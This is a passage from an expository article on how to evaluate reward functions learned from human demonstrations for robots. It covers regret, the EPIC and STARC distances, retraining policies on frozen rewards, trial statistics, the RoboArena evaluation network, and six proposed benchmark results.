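| Pushes, stops and remarks, plus errors the person later admits to having let pass | How much approval silence implies |
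| Failed attempts, with the moment and cause of each failure | What the reward should penalise |
| The same questions a week later | How consistent the person is |

Written wishes can also misstate what a person wants. Someone may write that coffee should never pass over a laptop, then carry it over one every morning. When the written wishes and the recorded behavior disagree, the researchers could show the person both and ask which the robot should follow.

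One possible study would have 40 people each demonstrate six tasks five times in each of three setups. That makes 3,600 demonstrations, or 20 hours of motion at 20 seconds each. This is much less than the 556 hours of driving in DriveIRL's data and the 1,360 hours behind TreeIRL, but its 600 demonstrations per task far exceed the 10 to 15 for MPAIL2. Masked IRL had 1,200 demonstrations, but they came from two experts, which is too few to show how much people differ. The test set should include only people and rooms that are absent from the training data.

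Everyone recorded should be able to agree separately to research use, public release and commercial training. Nobody can recall copies of a public video, and deleting the original doesn't remove its influence from a network already trained on it. The organisers could therefore keep the test recordings on their own server and let researchers submit rewards for scoring. This would also stop researchers from tuning their methods to the test set.

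### Predicting choices, and regret

We can't observe a person's true reward directly, so every measure relies on a substitute. A common one is to set aside some of the person's choices and count how many the learned reward predicts. To interpret the result, we need to know how consistent the person is. Suppose people give the same answer 82% of the time when asked twice about the same pair of motions. If their errors are independent and equally common both times, each answer is right about 90% of the time, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A perfect reward would then match only about 90% of the choices, so a score of 88% leaves little room for improvement.

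More seriously, this test covers only motions that somebody has recorded. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that a robot optimising a reward necessarily moves away from the data on which researchers checked that reward. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used recordings of an expert policy to train networks to predict the true reward in simple grid worlds and Atari games. The networks often learned a surprising rule that would fail if the game changed. Aljalbout and colleagues argue that, for robotics in general, a static test set cannot reflect the complexity of perceiving and acting.

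Masked IRL could calculate regret, the shortfall in true reward, because it had assigned the preferences. A test with a person's own preferences would need an estimate of regret, such as how many seconds the person would wait to get their favourite motion instead of the robot's.

Regret can also be low when a robot has learned the wrong preferences. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a robot that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. As long as A is available, the robot chooses it and the regret is zero. If A becomes unavailable, the robot chooses C, the user's last choice.

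### Distances between rewards

Comparing two rewards directly would avoid this problem, but subtracting one from the other doesn't show whether they lead to the same behaviour. Doubling every score in a reward produces a large difference without changing any decision, while reversing every sign produces the opposite behaviour but only a small difference if the scores are tiny.

Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called *Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison*, or EPIC. It first converts each reward into a standard form that removes potential shaping:

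C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently at random, and E is the average over them. In the gripper example, a potential of 10 at spot B adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward for moving to B. It also subtracts 10 from the reward for every step that leaves B, so the term γR(s′, A, S′) falls by 9 and cancels the bonus. The other two terms cancel the rest of the shaping.

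The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions:

D(R₁, R₂) = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale and shaping, about 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards, and 1 for opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues proved that, when the best policy for one reward is judged by the other, its regret is at most

16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

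where ‖R‖ is the size of the reward used as the judge, and K grows when the chosen transitions poorly cover those that the best policies would make. With γ = 0.99, the factor 16 / (1 − γ) is already 1,600, so the guarantee is useful only for very small distances.

The test of EPIC used a simulated maze in which a point has to get round a wall. Software that knew the true reward generated all the training data. The returns below are averages under the true reward, and values closer to zero are better.

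| Reward | EPIC distance, expert's transitions | EPIC distance, expert and random transitions | Return of the policy learned with the reward | Return of a new policy, same maze | Return of a new policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.10 | 0.06 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
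| Adversarial IRL, scoring states | 0.52 | 0.40 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, scoring states and actions | 0.93 | 0.89 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage", built to fool the measure | 0.00 | 0.40 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The Mirage reward equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. The expert never goes there, so the two rewards are almost identical on the expert's transitions. A new policy trained on Mirage does badly. Including random movements reveals the difference, but making them on a physical arm takes time and may break something.

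EPIC draws states independently, so it also scores impossible steps, such as a mug jumping across the room, and a learned reward may give such steps meaningless values. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe and colleagues, 2022) avoids many of these steps by using the way the environment responds to actions, but this requires a model of the robot's surroundings.

With incomplete data, EPIC may also fail to remove all the shaping. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) gives the remainder as γE[φ(S)] − γE[φ(S′)]. A constant remainder doesn't affect the result, because adding a constant doesn't change a correlation. But if researchers have to estimate the averages from a few recorded steps per state, the remainder can vary between states and distort the result.

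The STARC distances of Skalse, Motwani and colleagues also ignore how an action's reward is divided among its possible outcomes, which doesn't affect how policies rank in a fixed environment. They proved that a small STARC distance guarantees low worst-case regret, and that EPIC gives no such guarantee under their definition of regret, which covers all policies, not only optimal ones. However, a STARC distance applies to only one environment, so researchers would have to recalculate it with the new dynamics after the gripper wears out.

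All these distances require a true reward for comparison, which a real person cannot supply. Gleave and colleagues suggest training a substitute on a large set of human data. If the substitute is within 0.10 of the person's reward and the learned reward is within 0.05 of the substitute, the learned reward is at most 0.15 from the person's. However, nobody can measure that 0.10 directly. They also suggest checking whether different methods learn similar rewards. But if the lamp stood beside the laptop in every demonstration, several methods could learn the same wrong reward.

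### Ranking attempts

Researchers can also check whether the learned reward ranks whole robot attempts in the same order as people do, as in the tests of Robometer and FLORA. This check doesn't require knowing the true reward, and it includes bad attempts. However, a reward can rank attempts well just by scoring delivered mugs above dropped ones, even if the route has no effect on the score.

Differences in starting position can also distort the comparison. Potential shaping changes an attempt's total score by an amount that depends on where the attempt began. In one of Gleave and colleagues' examples, a distance based on total scores was 0.56 for two rewards that always favour the same behaviour. Attempts should therefore start from closely matched positions. Some pairs should also be two successes that differ only in how the robot moved.

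### Training a new policy on the frozen reward

The most demanding test is to freeze the learned reward, discard the policy trained with it, and train a new policy from scratch in a changed setting. In the maze, the policies that adversarial IRL trained alongside its rewards did as well as a policy trained on the true reward. New policies trained on the same frozen rewards failed, even before the wall moved. The rewards had been adequate for the steps their original policies took, but not for those of an untrained policy.

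McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, found a similar pattern with rewards learned from artificial comparisons. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, they varied how long the original policy trained while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Longer training improved the original policy, but new policies trained on its frozen reward performed worse. With longer training, most of the comparisons involved good attempts, and the researchers suspect that the reward learned too little about bad attempts to guide an untrained policy.

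In another of their experiments, an agent had to stay in one of two rooms. The original policies did about equally well with a single reward network or the average of five networks. With the average, every new policy matched or beat the original one, while with single networks some new policies scored close to zero. Testing only the original policies would not have revealed this difference.

Training a new policy is a hard test of a learned reward because the policy starts out clumsy, passes through mediocre behaviour, and searches for anything that scores well. An error in the reward at any of these stages can make it learn the wrong behaviour. Changing the setting also exposes rewards that fitted only the old one, such as the reward that failed when the gripper slipped. Predicting held-out choices is an easier test because the reward only has to be right about motions that people have already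 recorded.

A retrained policy can also fail because the RL algorithm failed, even though the learned reward was correct. On a robot, researchers should therefore train a second policy, with the same algorithm and amount of practice, on a reward already known to work. If that policy fails too, the test can't show whether the learned reward is correct. A bad reward can also pass by luck, so testing it in one changed setting is not enough. When Michaud and colleagues added a second goal to one of their grid worlds, the learned reward's scores were distorted, but the reward still produced a good policy.

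Researchers should fix the amount of training in advance and also report what happens when training continues past that point. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested rewards corrected with human feedback and found that they generally still worked for new policies and longer training. In a simulated glucose-monitoring task, however, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair.

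These studies used simulators. On physical robots, the final cost function from guided cost learning worked poorly with a new controller. FLORA's box-opening reward did much better, but the test used similar boxes and the same arm, and it didn't involve personal preferences.

### What 50 trials can show

Han and colleagues reported 82% success for MPAIL2 on pick-and-place, based on 50 trials, which corresponds to 41 successes. A standard 95% interval for the underlying success rate is

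[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With 41 successes in 50 trials (82%), the 95% Wilson confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 69% to 90%, so the robot might fail anywhere from about one time in ten to one time in three. For the last checkpoint, with 34 successes in 50 trials, the interval is about 54% to 79%.

Even these intervals are too narrow for predicting how well the method would work if it were trained again. The 50 trials came from three training runs, whose best-checkpoint success rates had a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. If each run counts as one observation, the usual interval for a small sample is 82 ± 30, or from 52% up to the maximum of 100%. Narrowing it would take more training runs, each with a different *seed* (the number that sets the software's random choices), because even a thousand more trials of the same three policies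 would hardly change it.

Comparing two methods takes more trials than most robot studies run. If one method truly succeeds 70% of the time and the other 80%, researchers need about 300 trials of each for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. They should also decide beforehand when to stop. If a team compares two equally good methods after each of five equal batches of trials and stops as soon as the difference looks significant at the 5% level, it will declare a false winner about 14% of the time. Similarly, the rule for choosing a training checkpoint must not depend on the final test results.

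Whoever scores the attempts should not know which method produced them, a precaution that the TreeIRL road tests may have lacked. A team that tries 20 settings of its own method but only one of the baseline gives its own method 20 chances to do well by luck. It is fairer to give each method the same number of settings and the same hours on the robot, and to have someone experienced with the baseline set it up.

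### RoboArena

Laboratories could share the cost of so many trials. A fixed set of tasks is difficult to reproduce at several sites, because lighting, camera angles and the robots themselves differ. Atreya and colleagues designed RoboArena to require matching conditions only within each comparison:

1. A central server picks two policies at random and doesn't tell the evaluator which ones they are.
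2. The evaluator arranges a scene and writes an instruction.
3. The robot attempts the task with one policy and then with the other, from closely matched starting positions.
4. The evaluator records the progress scores, a preference and the reasons for it.
5. The server combines the preferences from all sites into a ranking.

For the ranking, Atreya and colleagues extended the Boltzmann model for comparisons to allow for different types of task:

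P(A beats B) = Σₜ νₜ σ(θ_A + ψ_At − τₜ) [1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_Bt − τₜ)]

Here θ is a policy's general ability, τₜ is the difficulty of task type t, ψ is a policy's particular strength on that type, and νₜ is how common the type is. The function σ turns each total into a probability. If both policies succeed at an easy type 95% of the time, the chance that A succeeds where B fails is 0.95 × 0.05, or about 5%, so easy tasks rarely distinguish the two policies.

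The 2025 RoboArena trial compared seven policies at seven universities, with 612 pairwise comparisons. Evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, for a total of 4,284 attempts, and Atreya and colleagues ranked the policies by their average progress scores across all attempts to get a reference ranking. RoboArena's ranking was closer to this reference than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy. About 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. But the reference came from the same scenes, tasks and evaluators as the comparisons, which gave RoboArena an advantage over the conventional test.

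The project has grown since then. By June 2026, Hugging Face's *RoboArena* page listed data releases from August 2025 and February 2026. A release dated 17 July 2026 contains 3,883 evaluation sessions and 10,783 attempts, according to Claru's *RoboArena Dataset Snapshot* (2026), a catalogue entry from a company that sells robot data.

RoboArena's growth has also brought problems. Teams earn credits for evaluating other people's policies and can spend them to have their own evaluated. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams often left their assigned evaluations unfinished, and that the leaderboard now flags policies with few results. Unfinished evaluations can bias a ranking if evaluators tend to quit when a particular policy is doing badly. Atreya and colleagues had warned that they had not tested RoboArena against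 deliberate manipulation, and that a measure may become less reliable once people compete on it.

Cheaper tests may help screen policies early. NVIDIA reports that rankings on RoboLab, its simulated benchmark, correlate strongly with RoboArena's. Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen (2026), in *ArmnetBench v0.1*, tested policies in parallel on a farm of low-cost arms and released the failed attempts as well.

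RoboArena would need changes before it could test IRL. It ranks finished policies on one type of robot, so it can't show whether a reward still works on another arm. Evaluators also choose their own tasks, which makes it hard to vary one condition at a time. An IRL version could accept frozen rewards and have the host laboratory train new policies on them. Each evaluator would write down how they wanted the task done and seal the note before seeing either attempt. The organisers could then check whether the evaluator's choice between the attempts matched the note.

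### Six results that would count as progress

The results below are in rough order of difficulty, except replication, which could follow any of them. The numerical thresholds are proposals, and a research team should publish its own before collecting data.

1. *A learned reward works with new objects and on another robot.* Twenty people teach one arm how they want a task done. The researchers freeze the rewards and train new policies on a different make of arm, with objects that nobody demonstrated. Each person then judges ten pairs of attempts, without knowing which attempt used their own reward and which used another participant's. The test fails if people choose their own in fewer than 65% of the 200 pairs. A reward that captured only the task, and nothing about the person, would score about 50%. The participants need to have different wishes, or even perfect rewards could not pass.

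2. *IRL beats behaviour cloning and progress reward models at equal human effort.* Every method gets two hours of each user's time, including demonstrations, resets, corrections and labels. Behaviour cloning can spend all of it on extra demonstrations, while a progress reward model can spend it on supervised practice. Developers' work on pre-training goes in a separate column, because it serves many users. The outcome is the share of attempts that users accept as done the way they wanted. IRL fails if its lead over the better alternative is below 10 percentage points or the 95% interval for the lead includes zero. With success rates near 70% and 80%, that calls for at least 300 attempts per method.

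3. *The robot copes when an instruction leaves out something important.* A person has shown in earlier demonstrations that they care about an antique table, and now says only "bring me the coffee". The robot passes if it protects the table or asks about it. At least half the cases should involve unusual preferences, because a language model could guess the common ones. Other cases should leave out nothing that matters, to catch a robot that asks about everything. The test fails if the robot handles fewer than 90% of the important omissions correctly, or asks needless questions in more than 10% of the other cases. For a software agent booking flights, the missing detail could be the longest stopover the user would accept.

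4. *Untrained users succeed in their own homes.* Thirty households with no robotics experience teach a robot one of their own chores, using their own belongings and a short written guide. No researcher touches the robot, except in an emergency. Afterwards, each household compares the taught behaviour with the factory default without knowing which is which. At least 21 of the 30 should prefer what they taught, which would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. Households that give up count as failures, because the people who find the robot hardest to teach are the most likely to leave.

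5. *The benefit lasts for weeks.* The robot stays for eight weeks and logs every push, stop, spoken correction and chore that somebody redoes by hand. Interventions per chore should fall by half between the first two weeks and the last two, and by more than in homes where the robot stops learning after the first week. A falling count could also mean that people have given up, so use should stay above 80% of its initial level, and occasional questions should ask about errors that people let pass. Halfway through, the household changes one preference, and the robot should adapt within three corrections. Rare accidents need a separate analysis. Even 300 chores without a spill leave open a spill rate of up to about 1% at 95% confidence.

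6. *Another laboratory gets the same result.* The second team uses its own robots and participants and the published code and instructions, with no help from the original team. It fixes the analysis in advance and reports every training run, including those that broke down. The replication fails if the gain over the best baseline is less than half the original, or if its 95% interval includes zero. The second team needs enough runs and participants to detect the smaller gain, since otherwise a failure could simply mean that the study was too small.
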